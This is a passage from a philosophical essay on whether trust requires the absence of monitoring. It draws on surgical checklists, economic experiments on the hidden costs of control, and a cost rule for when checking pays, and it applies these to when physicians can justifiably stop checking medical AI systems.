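The choice also affects whether people can trust machines. The purely quantitative version allows people to trust software, but it also implies that the shopkeeper trusts the haulier. Keren's version excludes the shopkeeper, but also software, since a program is neither well disposed to its users nor moved by their dependence. A compromise would require only that the trustor monitors little because she thinks the trustee will probably succeed without it, which is roughly what Ferrario and colleagues called paradigmatic trust. This excludes the shopkeeper and most people like the solicitor, but still allows a doctor to trust a program she has found accurate. The manager remains a borderline case, since she expects the files to be shredded, but her reason for not watching is that watching is useless. The compromise also excludes the lost tourist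 and Nguyen's toddler, both of whom simple trust covers.

### Relying on goodwill without trusting

Extra-factor accounts also have counterexamples. A patient may know that her surgeon finds her tiresome and wouldn't mind never seeing her again. She can still trust the surgeon to operate carefully, because surgeons owe this to every patient. So goodwill doesn't seem necessary for trust. Hawley's commitment account handles this case better, but it has difficulty with small children, because a toddler can trust his father without having beliefs about what his father is committed to.

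Relying on someone's goodwill doesn't seem to be enough for trust either. Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster may rely on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. A man who befriends a widow in order to borrow her savings and disappear depends on her being fond of him and wanting to help, so he satisfies the goodwill account in its simplest form. Holton's remedy was the participant stance. On this view, the trickster doesn't trust the widow because he isn't ready to feel betrayed if she keeps her money.

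Cogley discusses the problem using the example of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and argues that the participant stance doesn't solve it. One reason for doubt is that a swindler may be capable of resentment. If the widow promises him the money on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday, he may feel that she has treated him badly. Her promise is also a problem for Hawley's account, because from Monday the swindler believes that she has a commitment and relies on her to meet it.

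The anti-monitoring account does no better unless its requirement of a shared goal excludes the trickster. If he stays at home while the widow goes to the bank, he relies on her without monitoring her and expects to gain. Whether two people share a goal depends on how one describes the goal. The widow doesn't share his goal of disappearing with her savings, but both of them want the money to reach his account, just as Hatherley's burglar and Jane both want her to be out of the house by nine.

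Loi and colleagues could insist that the relevant goal is the trustor's ultimate purpose. That would exclude far too much, since a manager who wants a market report to win a promotion can trust an analyst who doesn't care whether he gets it. They could instead require the trustor and trustee to pursue the goal together, which fits their statement that a shared goal must motivate the relation. The burglar and Jane aren't doing anything together, and neither were Kant and his neighbours. But the trickster and the widow are acting together, because they have arranged the payment between them, even though she is wrong about what it is for.

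A defender might conclude that the trickster does trust the widow to send the money, although he doesn't trust her in general and would never tell her his real name. Cogley would reject this, because he denies that Madoff trusted his victims even to do the particular thing he wanted. If Cogley is right, a person can rely on someone's goodwill, count on her promise and leave her unmonitored, and still not trust her.

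## Can one trust someone and still check on them?

A nurse who has worked with the same surgeon for ten years may say she trusts him completely, yet before every operation she asks him which knee he is operating on. If she is right, trust doesn't require the absence of monitoring. She could be right under the theory of Castelfranchi and Falcone, from whom Loi and colleagues took their definition of monitoring.

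### Trust in a person and trust in an arrangement

In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that control works against strict trust, meaning trust in the other person's own willingness and competence. But someone deciding whether to rely on another person needs enough confidence in the whole arrangement, of which that person's qualities are only one part. They call this wider confidence global trust and think control can complete it.

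Suppose a manager won't promise a client a market report unless he is 90 per cent sure it will be good, and he is only 75 per cent sure that his new analyst will write a good one on her own. He sets aside an hour on Wednesday to review her draft, which brings him to 90 per cent, so he makes the promise. His opinion of the analyst hasn't changed, but the review makes up for the strict trust he lacks.

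Loi and colleagues can describe this manager in much the same way, with 75 per cent as the value of the perceived reliability function with no monitoring and 90 per cent as its value with an hour of monitoring. But because the function hasn't changed, their first axiom implies that the hour lowers his trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that the hour lowers only his need for strict trust, and that his global trust has gone up. So far, the two accounts differ mostly in which of these things they call trust. Ordinary usage seems to favour Loi and colleagues. If the manager told the analyst that he trusted her more now that he had arranged to read her draft, she would think he was joking.

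Castelfranchi and Falcone keep both notions because they think trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and that a trustor needs some theory of the trustee's mind. In a companion paper, *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they object to economists and game theorists who treat trust as a single number. A figure of 90 per cent doesn't show whether the manager is counting on the analyst's diligence or on his own corrections, and he will need to know which if another meeting takes up his Wednesday and he can't make them.

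Their bolder claim is that control can increase even strict trust, by making the trustee more willing or more effective. This is more convincing for competence than for willingness, at least where the willingness depends on the control continuing. An analyst who works harder only because of the Wednesday meeting will presumably stop doing so when her manager cancels it. He has good grounds for confidence in her under supervision, but he has learned little about her autonomous willingness, which strict trust is supposed to concern. If his corrections teach her to spot her own mistakes, however, she will still be better at the job when he stops reading her drafts.

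Control also requires trust. If the manager pays a freelance editor to check the draft, he has to trust the editor. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002), in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, add that he may also need to trust whatever authority backs the control, and to trust the analyst to respond properly to being checked. O'Neill makes a related point about institutions with her regress of auditors. The need to trust those who exercise control also helps explain the case of Baier's customers, who fear that other shoppers may poison the food but rely on the security guards to deter them. The customers trust the guards without monitoring them, which is consistent with the anti-monitoring account. But defenders of the account still have to say whether the guards' work counts against the customers' trust in the other shoppers.

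Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two functions of control. Pushing or influencing control is meant to prevent violations and mistakes, like a visible camera above a till. Safety or adjustment control is meant to prevent damage after something has gone wrong, as when a colleague recounts the till at closing time and corrects the wrong entries before the accounts go out. An employee might resent the camera but welcome the recount, since anyone can miscount. Loi and colleagues' model combines both kinds of control into a single cost, so it can't directly represent this difference.

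### A checklist, a driving lesson and a ledger

The nurse's question about the knee is part of a checklist that the surgical team reads aloud before the first cut to confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the side of the body. A wrong answer stops the operation, so the nurse is both finding something out and ready to intervene. The check also takes staff time. By Loi and colleagues' definition, she is monitoring the surgeon.

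A defender of the account can reply that trust comes in degrees and that a checklist is very little monitoring. Suppose the checklist takes £50 worth of staff time and the stakes are about £50,000 whether or not the team uses it. With q = 2, the formula gives a trust level of 0.999. Having a second surgeon watch the whole operation would cost far more and lower the figure further. On this reply, the nurse exaggerates only slightly when she says she trusts the surgeon completely.

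But the cost of a check doesn't always reflect how much doubt prompted it. One morning the nurse smells alcohol on the surgeon's breath and asks him, in the same words as usual, which knee he is about to operate on. The question takes no longer than usual. She now thinks the operation is much more likely to go wrong, so suppose the stakes have fallen to £10,000. Under the formula, her trust is still 0.995. It has fallen, as it should, but by less than half a percentage point, while most people would say that her trust in him had collapsed.

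Keren's account explains the second morning well, because the nurse no longer believes the surgeon is trustworthy. The first morning is harder to explain. The team asks the usual question as a precaution against operating on the wrong side, so the account seems to imply that the nurse doesn't fully trust the surgeon to get the side right, even after ten years without a mistake.

The defender could accept this and divide up the task. The nurse trusts the surgeon to repair the knee, and she doesn't watch his stitches. She doesn't trust him, or anyone else, to remember the correct side every time without a prompt. Three-place trust allows this division, and it fits how people explain checklists, by saying that good surgeons also forget things. But the nurse would probably reject the second half of the description. She might say that she trusts him to remember and checks anyway, because the patient's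 leg matters more than her confidence in him.

The driving lesson is easier to reconcile with the anti-monitoring account. A mother sits beside her careful seventeen-year-old daughter, watching the road and ready to pull the handbrake. She trusts her daughter not to show off or look at her phone, but doesn't yet trust her to judge the speed of traffic at a roundabout. The monitoring makes up for the skill her daughter lacks. As the daughter improves, her mother comments less, watches the road less, and eventually lets her drive alone.

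Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that control has built trust here, and the defender can agree. The lessons in March helped the mother to trust her daughter in July, but they didn't mean that she already trusted her in March. The defender can give the same answer to Gordon's suggestion that monitoring can help people trust each other again after a betrayal. A husband who shows his wife his phone every evening may regain her trust, but she doesn't yet fully trust him while she still needs to see it.

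The answer works less well when the checking never tapers off. The nurse will ask about the knee for the rest of her career, whatever the surgeon's record, so her questions can't be a step toward no longer checking on him.

Double-entry bookkeeping is another check that never ends. The clerk records every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and a credit to another, so total debits should equal total credits. If the company buys a printer for £400, she credits the cash account and debits the equipment account. If she types £40 in one of them by mistake, the totals differ by £360 and she looks for the error. Nobody thinks a company distrusts its clerk because it keeps its books this way.

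This isn't a strong counterexample, however, because the clerk is checking her own work. If the owner never looks at the totals, he isn't monitoring her in Loi and colleagues' sense. He might pay for an extra hour of her time each week, but as part of the job. The check also catches slips, not dishonesty. A clerk who steals £400 can enter it as repairs in both places, and the columns will balance. An owner who leaves her alone with the ledger therefore still trusts her not to steal, and theft is most of his risk.

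### Checks that a rule imposes

In all these cases, one could say that people check simply because a rule requires it. The hospital requires the checklist, so the nurse would have to ask her question even if she thought it pointless. Similarly, a manager might consider his analyst superb but read her drafts because a clause in the client's contract requires it, and a doctor might verify what an AI system reports because her hospital obliges her to. We can't infer anything about the manager's trust from the hours he spends on the drafts. At most, the clause shows what the client thinks of reports in general.

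The defender can use this to dismiss many supposed counterexamples, but only by changing the account. Loi and colleagues measure the monitoring that the trustor intends at the outset, and the manager does intend to read the drafts. Under their formula, the hours he plans to spend reading lower his trust even if the contract requires them. To exclude those hours, the account would have to measure how much he would monitor if he were free to decide.

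That change would also help with the frightened shopkeeper. The formula treats his reliance as full trust because a gang forbids him to check the haulier's crates, but he would count them if he were free to decide. Checking under compulsion, or not checking because it is forbidden, would then be no evidence of how much someone trusts, which seems right. The result would be closer to Keren's view, in which it matters whether the trustor would be willing not to check.

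It would also remove much of the account's practical appeal. Taddeo wanted something observers could measure, such as hours of supervision or money spent, and so did Loi and colleagues. An observer can count the hours the manager spends on the drafts, but not the hours he would have spent without the contract. To estimate those, the observer would have to ask him or compare him with managers who have no such clause. His answer may be unreliable if he has read drafts under the contract for so long that he no longer knows what he would do without it.

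If the hospital dropped the checklist, the nurse might still ask about the knee because she thinks it is good practice. She would then be checking entirely by her own choice, so the defender could no longer explain her checking by the rule and would have to rely on degrees of trust or on dividing the task.

### What control does to effort

Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that control makes people more reliable in some circumstances and less reliable in others. Experiments can test this claim, but they can't test in the same way whether trust is, by definition, the absence of control. Philosophers who disagree about whether trust excludes checking could all accept a finding that people work less hard under control.

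The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported the best-known experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to the other player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the agent free to give any amount, including nothing.

When a minimum of 10 points could be imposed, agents who were left free gave an average of 23.0 points, while agents who had to give at least 10 gave 17.5. When the minimum was 5, the averages were 25.1 and 12.2. The minimum forced selfish agents to give something, but it also led many agents who would have given well above it to give less. With a minimum of 20, the gain from selfish agents made up for most of the loss. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit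 on their freedom.

Their reaction shows how people interpret control, but it doesn't show that control and distrust are the same thing. People can take control as a sign of distrust without equating the two. Falk and Kosfeld's principals also didn't monitor anyone in the sense that Loi and colleagues use. Imposing a minimum limited what the agent could do, but the principals found nothing out, paid nothing and couldn't correct the agent afterwards.

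In some sessions, the experimenters set the minimum and the principal had no choice. Agents in these sessions gave more than agents whose own principal had imposed the same minimum, and they had no reason to take the limit as the principal's opinion of them. This fits the view that one can infer little about people from checks they are required to make.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but smaller than the original figures imply. In *Hidden costs of control*, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with a total of 476 participants from student subject pools. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of forcing selfish agents to give something. A principal who had read only the 2006 paper might be too reluctant to impose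 a minimum.

One-off games between strangers are very different from a job. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 effect sizes from 70 independent samples to study how employees are affected when employers use cameras, software and other devices to record what they do. They expected monitoring to be associated with better performance, as an earlier meta-analysis had found. Economic theory predicts the same, because if employees would rather work less for the same salary, they should work more when their employer can see them.

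| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

Counterproductive behaviour includes working less than agreed, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. The correlations are small, and one of 0.10 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation between workers. Where the data come from ordinary workplaces, causation may also run the other way, since a firm with more theft has more reason to install cameras. But the result for performance is a problem for employers who justify surveillance by its effect on output.

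Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen monitoring's effects on workers, and concluded that laboratory studies probably understate its effects on satisfaction, stress and performance in real jobs. They didn't analyse trust, which fewer studies had measured, but their explanation for the counterproductive behaviour involves it. Workers who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may feel that the employer has broken an understanding between them and try to get even.

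According to Scientific American, a 2024 study of more than 3,500 workers in Canada also found that those who thought their employer was watching them reported more pressure and less autonomy. The study compared workers by what they believed, so the difference may be partly because unhappy workers are quicker to suspect surveillance.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In a field experiment published in 2002, the criminologist Daniel Nagin and three colleagues varied how much a company monitored its call-centre employees. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, a significant fraction shirked more when monitoring fell, as a theory of rational cheating predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't respond at all. The difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them in general. Results like these suggest that no statement simpler than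 Castelfranchi and Falcone's vague "depending on the circumstances" would be true of everyone.

### What watching does to the watcher

Checking may also affect the beliefs of the person who does it. In an early experiment by the psychologist Lloyd Strickland (1958), participants played supervisors with two subordinates, who were in fact fictitious. Both subordinates did similar work with similar results, but the supervisors monitored one more than the other. They ended up trusting the more heavily monitored subordinate less.

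This looks perverse, because the supervisors had seen more good work from the subordinate they trusted less. In *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) suggest that the supervisors may have attributed the closely watched subordinate's good work to the monitoring. They compare this with a 2002 study by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, in which people who saw others comply with a contract attributed their compliance to the contract.

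The supervisors' conclusion was partly reasonable. The subordinate they rarely checked had produced good results mostly unwatched, which is evidence that he could work without supervision. They had little such evidence about the other subordinate, but that lack wasn't evidence that he worked badly alone. A supervisor who thinks it is may keep watching him and so never find out how he works unsupervised. The supervisor's distrust would then last indefinitely, even if the subordinate had done nothing wrong.

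Strickland's finding doesn't establish Loi and colleagues' first axiom. The axiom applies only when the perceived reliability function stays fixed, and Strickland's supervisors seem to have formed different opinions of the two subordinates because they watched one more closely. On the anti-monitoring account, they would have trusted that subordinate less while watching him even if their opinions of both had been identical.

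Schweitzer and colleagues found that watching can also have the opposite effect. In their experiments, each pair of people played many rounds of a version of the investment game together. In the first of four studies, with 182 participants at an American university, the trustor could pass up to five points in each round, and the experimenters quadrupled them. After a monitored round, the trustor learned what the trustee had returned, but the trustor learned nothing about unmonitored rounds until the end of the experiment. The experimenters varied how often monitoring occurred and whether the trustee knew about it in advance.

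Trustees behaved well when they knew that a round would be monitored, and exploited their partners when they knew it wouldn't be. The trustors mistook the good behaviour they saw for good character, and kept passing points in rounds they couldn't check. So monitoring increased trust over time, as Castelfranchi and Falcone said it could, even though the trustees were willing to cooperate only while they were monitored.

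Such results can't decide the philosophical question, because the experimenters' definitions already assumed something close to the anti-monitoring account. They called a trustor's behaviour "trusting" only when he passed points in an unmonitored round, and a trustee's behaviour "trustworthy" only when nobody could observe it. They called returning points under observation "compliance". A trustor who passed all five points in a monitored round may have trusted his partner a great deal, but by their definition this didn't count as trusting behaviour.

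Strickland's supervisors perhaps gave the watched person too little credit, while Schweitzer's trustors gave him too much. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Strickland's participants could compare two workers, one of whom had done well with little supervision, which would have drawn attention to the effect of watching. Schweitzer's trustors each had one partner and saw him only at his best. A manager who visits a branch office twice a year, always with a week's notice, is in much the same position.

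## When is it warranted to stop checking?

Checking takes time and money, so people sometimes have good reason to stop, regardless of what they think of the trustee. Knowing what a check is worth makes it easier to tell this reason apart from trust.

### What a check is worth

A clerk prepares invoices, and about 2 per cent of them contain an error. Each error that reaches a customer costs the company $500. If the office manager reads an invoice before it goes out, she has an 80 per cent chance of catching any error in it. Without reading it, she expects to lose 2 per cent of $500, or $10. If she reads it, the errors she misses still cost her $2 on average, so reading saves $8. It is worth doing if it takes less than $8 worth of her time. In general, a check pays when:

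cost of the check < chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided

If the clerk got 5 per cent of invoices wrong, the same reading would be worth $20.

A check can also raise false alarms. If the manager wrongly queries one correct invoice in twenty, and each query wastes $20 of the clerk's time, reading an invoice is worth about $7 instead of $8. A second, equally skilled reader would save at most $1.60 per invoice, because only 0.4 per cent of invoices still contain an error after the manager has read them.

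The rule can justify not checking someone who doesn't deserve trust. Suppose only a specialist could check the invoices, at $100 each. The manager then shouldn't check the clerk who gets 2 per cent of them wrong, but she also shouldn't check a clerk who gets 20 per cent wrong, because checking each of his invoices is worth only $80. The rule also justifies not checking the assistant who ignores every correction.

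The rule can also justify checking someone whose record is excellent. Suppose a surgeon would operate on the wrong knee once in 10,000 operations, and the mistake would cost £1 million. A checklist that catches 80 per cent of such mistakes is then worth £80 per operation. That is more than the £50 it takes in staff time, so the nurse should keep using it.

To apply the rule, the manager needs to know how often the clerk makes mistakes, which she learns partly by checking. The rule leaves out this benefit of checking because it counts only the loss on the invoice in front of her.

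### Stopping after three good rounds

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied when people should stop checking a partner they deal with repeatedly. Their game is a forerunner of the one in which Perret and colleagues later counted the checks that players spent points on. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. A player normally gives up 0.25 points to find out what the partner did, and a pair plays about 50 rounds. In one of their examples, the partner is a sales program on a shopping website. It cooperates by selling products that match the customer's preferences and defects by pushing a warranty, and the customer has to spend time finding out which it did.

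Some players always cooperate and others always defect. Tit-for-tat players copy their partner's last move and check every round, which lowers their payoff. The other two strategies, trusting and exploiting, were later reused by Perret and colleagues. A player wins trust once its cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. After that, a trusting partner checks only a random quarter of the rounds, and an exploiting partner starts to defect.

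The following totals come from applying these payoffs to 50 rounds.

| Player | Partner | Player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 37.5 |
| Trusting | Trusting | 46.3 |
| Trusting | Exploiter | −12.5 |
| Exploiter | Trusting | 10.3 |
| Always defects | Trusting | 2 |

Two trusting players do better than two tit-for-tat players because they avoid most of the payoff loss from checking. An exploiter can defect about four times before a trusting partner catches it, and after that it earns nothing. It would have done much better by continuing to cooperate.

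In the model, players tend to copy others who score higher, and occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculated how much of the time each strategy would dominate a population of 100. The trusting strategy was the most common when each check lowered a player's score by between 0 and about 0.3 points. When checks didn't lower the score, tit-for-tat did about as well, since trusting saved no points. When checks lowered the score a lot, players who always defected dominated most of the time, although there was still more cooperation than in a population without the trusting and exploiting strategies.

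Trusting players need to keep checking occasionally. If they checked only one round in 30, an exploiter would score about 50 points against a trusting player, slightly more than the 49 that two trusting players would each score together. Han and colleagues found that the trusting strategy did best at an intermediate rate of checking, unless checks were free. Players who checked more often wasted points, and those who checked less often were exploited. When checks used few points and trusting players rarely checked, there was less cooperation than if nobody had used the trusting strategy.

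How much is at stake also matters. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same number but kept the deduction for each check fixed. In games of about 20 rounds, trusting players did well when the payoffs were moderate. When the payoffs were a tenth of the normal size, the deduction was too large relative to the gains from cooperation, and most players always defected. When the payoffs were a thousand times the normal size, exploiters dominated, because a short game left too little time to recover from a betrayal. In longer games, trusting players remained the most common even when the stakes were high.

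These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that a check always reveals the truth, which favours trusting players. But another is that exploiters know exactly when their partner will stop checking, which Han and colleagues call the worst case for trust. They suggest that people should avoid revealing when they stop checking.

The model shows when a habit of stopping is worthwhile on average, but not whether a particular partner deserves to be left unchecked, because an exploiter and a trusting player have identical records for the first three rounds. Three rounds are also weak evidence of reliability, since a clerk who gets one invoice in five wrong has about an even chance of getting three in a row right. To rule out an error rate of 2 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, the manager would need to check about 150 invoices in a row without finding an error, even if her checks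 never missed one.

### Grounds in a reliable process

A record is especially important when nobody can follow how the trustee works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. Large computer simulations take more steps than anyone could go through, so if justified belief required going through them all, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation's result.

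Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject this requirement. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it usually gives trustworthy results. They adapted it from Alvin Goldman's more general theory of justified belief and borrow his example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but a lucky good cup from an unreliable machine gives no such assurance. Someone who knows the machine is reliable can expect good coffee without knowing how the machine works.

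Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation tests whether its results match real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which asks whether models built in different ways give the same result. For instance, one research team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that started from the same conditions. One simulated individual people and the other simulated populations linked by travel. According to Durán and Formanek, agreement between such models supports the reliability of both. The other two sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement, which they consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They don't offer a way to measure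 how much each source contributes.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to show that a process is reliable to be justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek partly restore this requirement. A researcher can believe a result without justifying every method behind it, but if she claims that a particular test is reliable, she has to give reasons. Those reasons will rest on other methods, which may also need support. Durán and Formanek say they can't tell where this chain of support ends. O'Neill's auditors raise the same problem, because they also need somebody to trust them.

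Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses by a method no physician can follow. On this view, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right if the program is reliable. They add that a system's reliability can differ between hospitals, and cite IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example. A good record at one hospital may therefore be a poor reason to stop checking at another.

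However, "most of the time" is too imprecise to determine when to stop checking. Clerks with error rates of 2 and 5 per cent both get their invoices right most of the time, so the manager can justifiably believe that the next invoice from either is correct. If reading an invoice costs $12, she should still read the second clerk's work, where a check is worth $20, but not the first clerk's. She needs a justified estimate of each clerk's error rate, which computational reliabilism in this form doesn't provide. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the theory needs a fuller account of how its indicators make a system reliable.

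A good overall record also doesn't guarantee that each result is correct. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero's *Prior to Trust* describes a hypothetical program that identifies pictures of wolves and has done well in tests. It labels a picture of a Siberian husky as a wolf. Someone who knows little about dogs accepts the label. A dog trainer knows that the tests were good and still considers the program reliable, but she rejects this label because she recognises the breed. She can use her knowledge to correct the program only if she looks at the picture.

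Even justified belief in a result may not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first. A physician who has stopped checking whether the predictions are correct still has to decide how to treat the baby.

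Accounts also differ on what the trustor needs to know. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends an externalist version of computational reliabilism, on which a belief can be justified because the algorithm is in fact reliable. Ferrario and Loi hold that computational reliabilism need not be externalist, since Durán and Formanek require people to test for reliability. For someone deciding whether to stop checking, evidence of reliability matters more than the fact of it. A physician can't reasonably stop checking a program because it is reliable if she has no evidence that it is.

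### Trust that would change if the system did

Even when there is evidence that a system is trustworthy, people may trust it for other reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) therefore defines warranted trust by its cause. In the paper, trusting an AI system means believing that it will keep to a "contract", such as making accurate predictions or not discriminating by race, while accepting the risk that it won't. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping to it. Trust is warranted if this trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the system can do would change the trust.

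Suppose a user trusts a program because it has an attractive interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good interface and good predictions, so the two often go together. But if someone secretly made the predictions worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the program as much as before. His trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the predictions happen to be excellent.

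Researchers could test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted by measuring that trust before and after they damage the system, improve it or replace it with one that is always right. The larger the change in trust, the more of the original trust was warranted. Asking people whether they trust the system would not be enough, because someone who trusts it because of an appealing interface may give the same answer as someone who has studied the test results.

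People can acquire warranted trust in a system from its reasoning, if they understand it and find it sensible, or from its behaviour. Evidence about its behaviour can be an expert's opinion, or results from actual use or test cases. Jacovi and Miller point out that such results are a good guide only if the cases are representative, the measurements capture the contract in question, and conditions have barely changed since the test. For example, a program that did well on last year's patients may do worse this year if conditions have changed.

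### The four physicians

Ferrario and Loi combine these ideas with the anti-monitoring account. On their view, the system's actual trustworthiness should cause the trustor to have a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief should cause the trustor to check less. The reduction in checking must also be justified. They call this justified and warranted paradigmatic trust.

The cost rule helps show what the last causal step involves. Suppose reading an invoice costs $12 and the manager learns that the clerk's error rate has fallen from 5 to 2 per cent. The value of reading falls from $20 to $8, so she stops, and her improved opinion of the clerk is the cause. If the error rate had stayed at 5 per cent and the cost of reading had risen to $25, she would also have stopped under the same rule, but her opinion of the clerk would not have been the cause. Only in the first case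 can she have the trust that Ferrario and Loi describe.

They illustrate their view with four physicians who use a medical AI system.

| Belief that the system is trustworthy | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Justified and warranted | Trained physician | Careful physician |
| Absent or poorly founded | Enthusiastic physician | Sceptical physician |

The trained physician knows the system from long use and has discussed it at length with the engineers who designed it. If he rarely checks it because of his well-founded belief in it, his trust is justified and warranted. The careful physician also has good grounds for his belief, but keeps checking because he thinks the system needs supervision.

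The enthusiastic physician checks as little as the trained one. He relies on the system because colleagues have praised it or because it is easy to use. If the system is good, his patients may do just as well, but he would probably have relied on a bad system if its users had been as enthusiastic. The sceptical physician started her job a few days ago and has never used the system. She checks a lot, which is sensible because she doesn't yet know how reliable it is. Ferrario and Loi allow that her lack of trust could count as calibrated, since very low trust is appropriate in her position.

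Counting checks would not distinguish the trained physician from the enthusiast, or the careful physician from the sceptic, so researchers would also have to ask what each physician believes and why. Ferrario and Loi suggest that a physician could form a justified belief by comparing the system's diagnoses with the ones he would have made without it. This works if his own diagnoses are good. But if the system is better than he is, many of the disagreements will be his mistakes, and he may trust it too little. Comparing both sets of diagnoses with later test results, such as biopsies, would be safer.

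The four cases leave out some combinations, because Ferrario and Loi assume for simplicity that a belief is either both justified and warranted or neither. In a note, they mention a physician who stops checking because the system has a new feature that displays statistics about its training data. They call this trust warranted but not justified. It is hard to see why his trust is warranted, since the feature seems no more closely connected to the quality of the predictions than Jacovi and Miller's attractive interface.

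Trust that is justified but not warranted may be common, though it has been said to be of little practical interest. Suppose a hospital tested a system thoroughly last year, and the manufacturer has since updated it. A physician who doesn't know about the update still has good evidence for trusting the system, and the new version happens to be just as accurate. Her belief that the system is accurate is true and arguably justified, but she would still hold it if the update had ruined the system.

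Another note describes a physician who has read about the system's good test results in an academic journal, so his belief in it is true and justified. He can't check the system because his hospital doesn't let him choose whether to supervise it, though he wishes it did. Ferrario and Loi say he doesn't have warranted paradigmatic trust, because his belief isn't why he refrains from checking. This is the right result, and it also fits Keren's view, since the physician would check if he could.

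A different physician might be under the same restriction but be so convinced by the test results that she wouldn't check even if her hospital allowed it. Taken literally, the causal condition excludes her too, since the restriction would keep her from checking no matter what she believed. Yet she seems to trust the system as much as a colleague who is free to check. Ferrario and Loi could include her by asking what her belief would lead her to do if she were free to choose. An observer couldn't find this out by counting checks, as with the manager whose contract requires him to read every draft.

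### How much trust is appropriate

Trust can respond to a system's real abilities and still be excessive. A physician might become more confident whenever the system improves and less confident whenever it gets worse, but always think it makes half as many errors as it does. Jacovi and Miller's experiment would show that his trust responds to the system, but not whether he trusts it the right amount.

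Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it is at the right level. John Lee and Katrina See introduced this use of the word in a 2004 article on automation. Ferrario and Loi quote them as saying that calibrated trust "matches" what the system can do and so leads to appropriate use. People who trust a system too much tend to misuse it, while people who trust it too little tend not to use it when they should. Ferrario and Loi interpret calibration as a match between trust and trustworthiness at every level of trustworthiness, and add that calibrated trust need not be warranted. For example, a buyer might trust programs in proportion to their price. If price happened to track quality perfectly, his trust would be calibrated but not warranted, because the programs' quality wouldn't be its cause.

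Calibration is harder to define if trust is the absence of monitoring than if it is a belief about how often the system is right. Such a belief can be compared directly with the system's accuracy, but the appropriate amount of checking also depends on the cost of a check and the losses it would prevent. If a system is right 98 per cent of the time, each error costs $500, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors, checking a result saves $8 on average. The user should then check every result if a check costs $5 and none if it costs $10, leaving aside what the checks would teach her.

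*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) focuses on such beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief, such as being 90 per cent confident that a diagnosis is correct. Ferrario distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its trustworthiness as users perceive it, and allows both to change over time. On his account, a credence in a system's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from a way of assessing the system that tends to produce calibrated credences. He is again using reliabilism, but applies it to the user's way of judging the system rather than to the system itself.

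Suppose one physician compares 200 randomly chosen diagnoses from a diagnostic program with biopsy results, and another goes by how confident the program's wording sounds. Both correctly conclude that the program is right 90 per cent of the time. Only the first physician's credence is justified, because her method would usually have given a good estimate for other programs too. A justified credence also helps with the vagueness of "most of the time", since it can be put into the cost rule as an error rate. But finding out whether a method tends to give calibrated credences again requires checking, because somebody has to compare those credences with how well the systems perform.

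### Noticing that the trustee has changed

A trustor who had good grounds to stop checking last year may no longer have them. Suppose the manager goes from reading every invoice to reading one in 50, because each reading costs $12 and is worth only $8. A new clerk then takes over and gets 10 per cent of invoices wrong. Reading an invoice is now worth $40, so the manager should go back to reading them all. But if she has an 80 per cent chance of spotting an error in an invoice she reads, the clerk will process 625 invoices on average before she catches one. By then, the clerk will have made about 62 errors, costing the company about $25,000 more than errors at the old rate would have.

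If the manager had read one invoice in ten, she would have caught an error after about 125 invoices, and the extra loss would have been about $5,000. Her reading time would have cost $1.20 per invoice instead of 24 cents. An occasional check can therefore be worth more than the cost rule suggests, because it may show that the error rate has changed. Trusting players in Han and colleagues' model benefit in the same way, but their problem is easier. Any check will expose an exploiter, which defects in every round once it has won their trust, while a clerk who gets one invoice in ten wrong will pass most checks.

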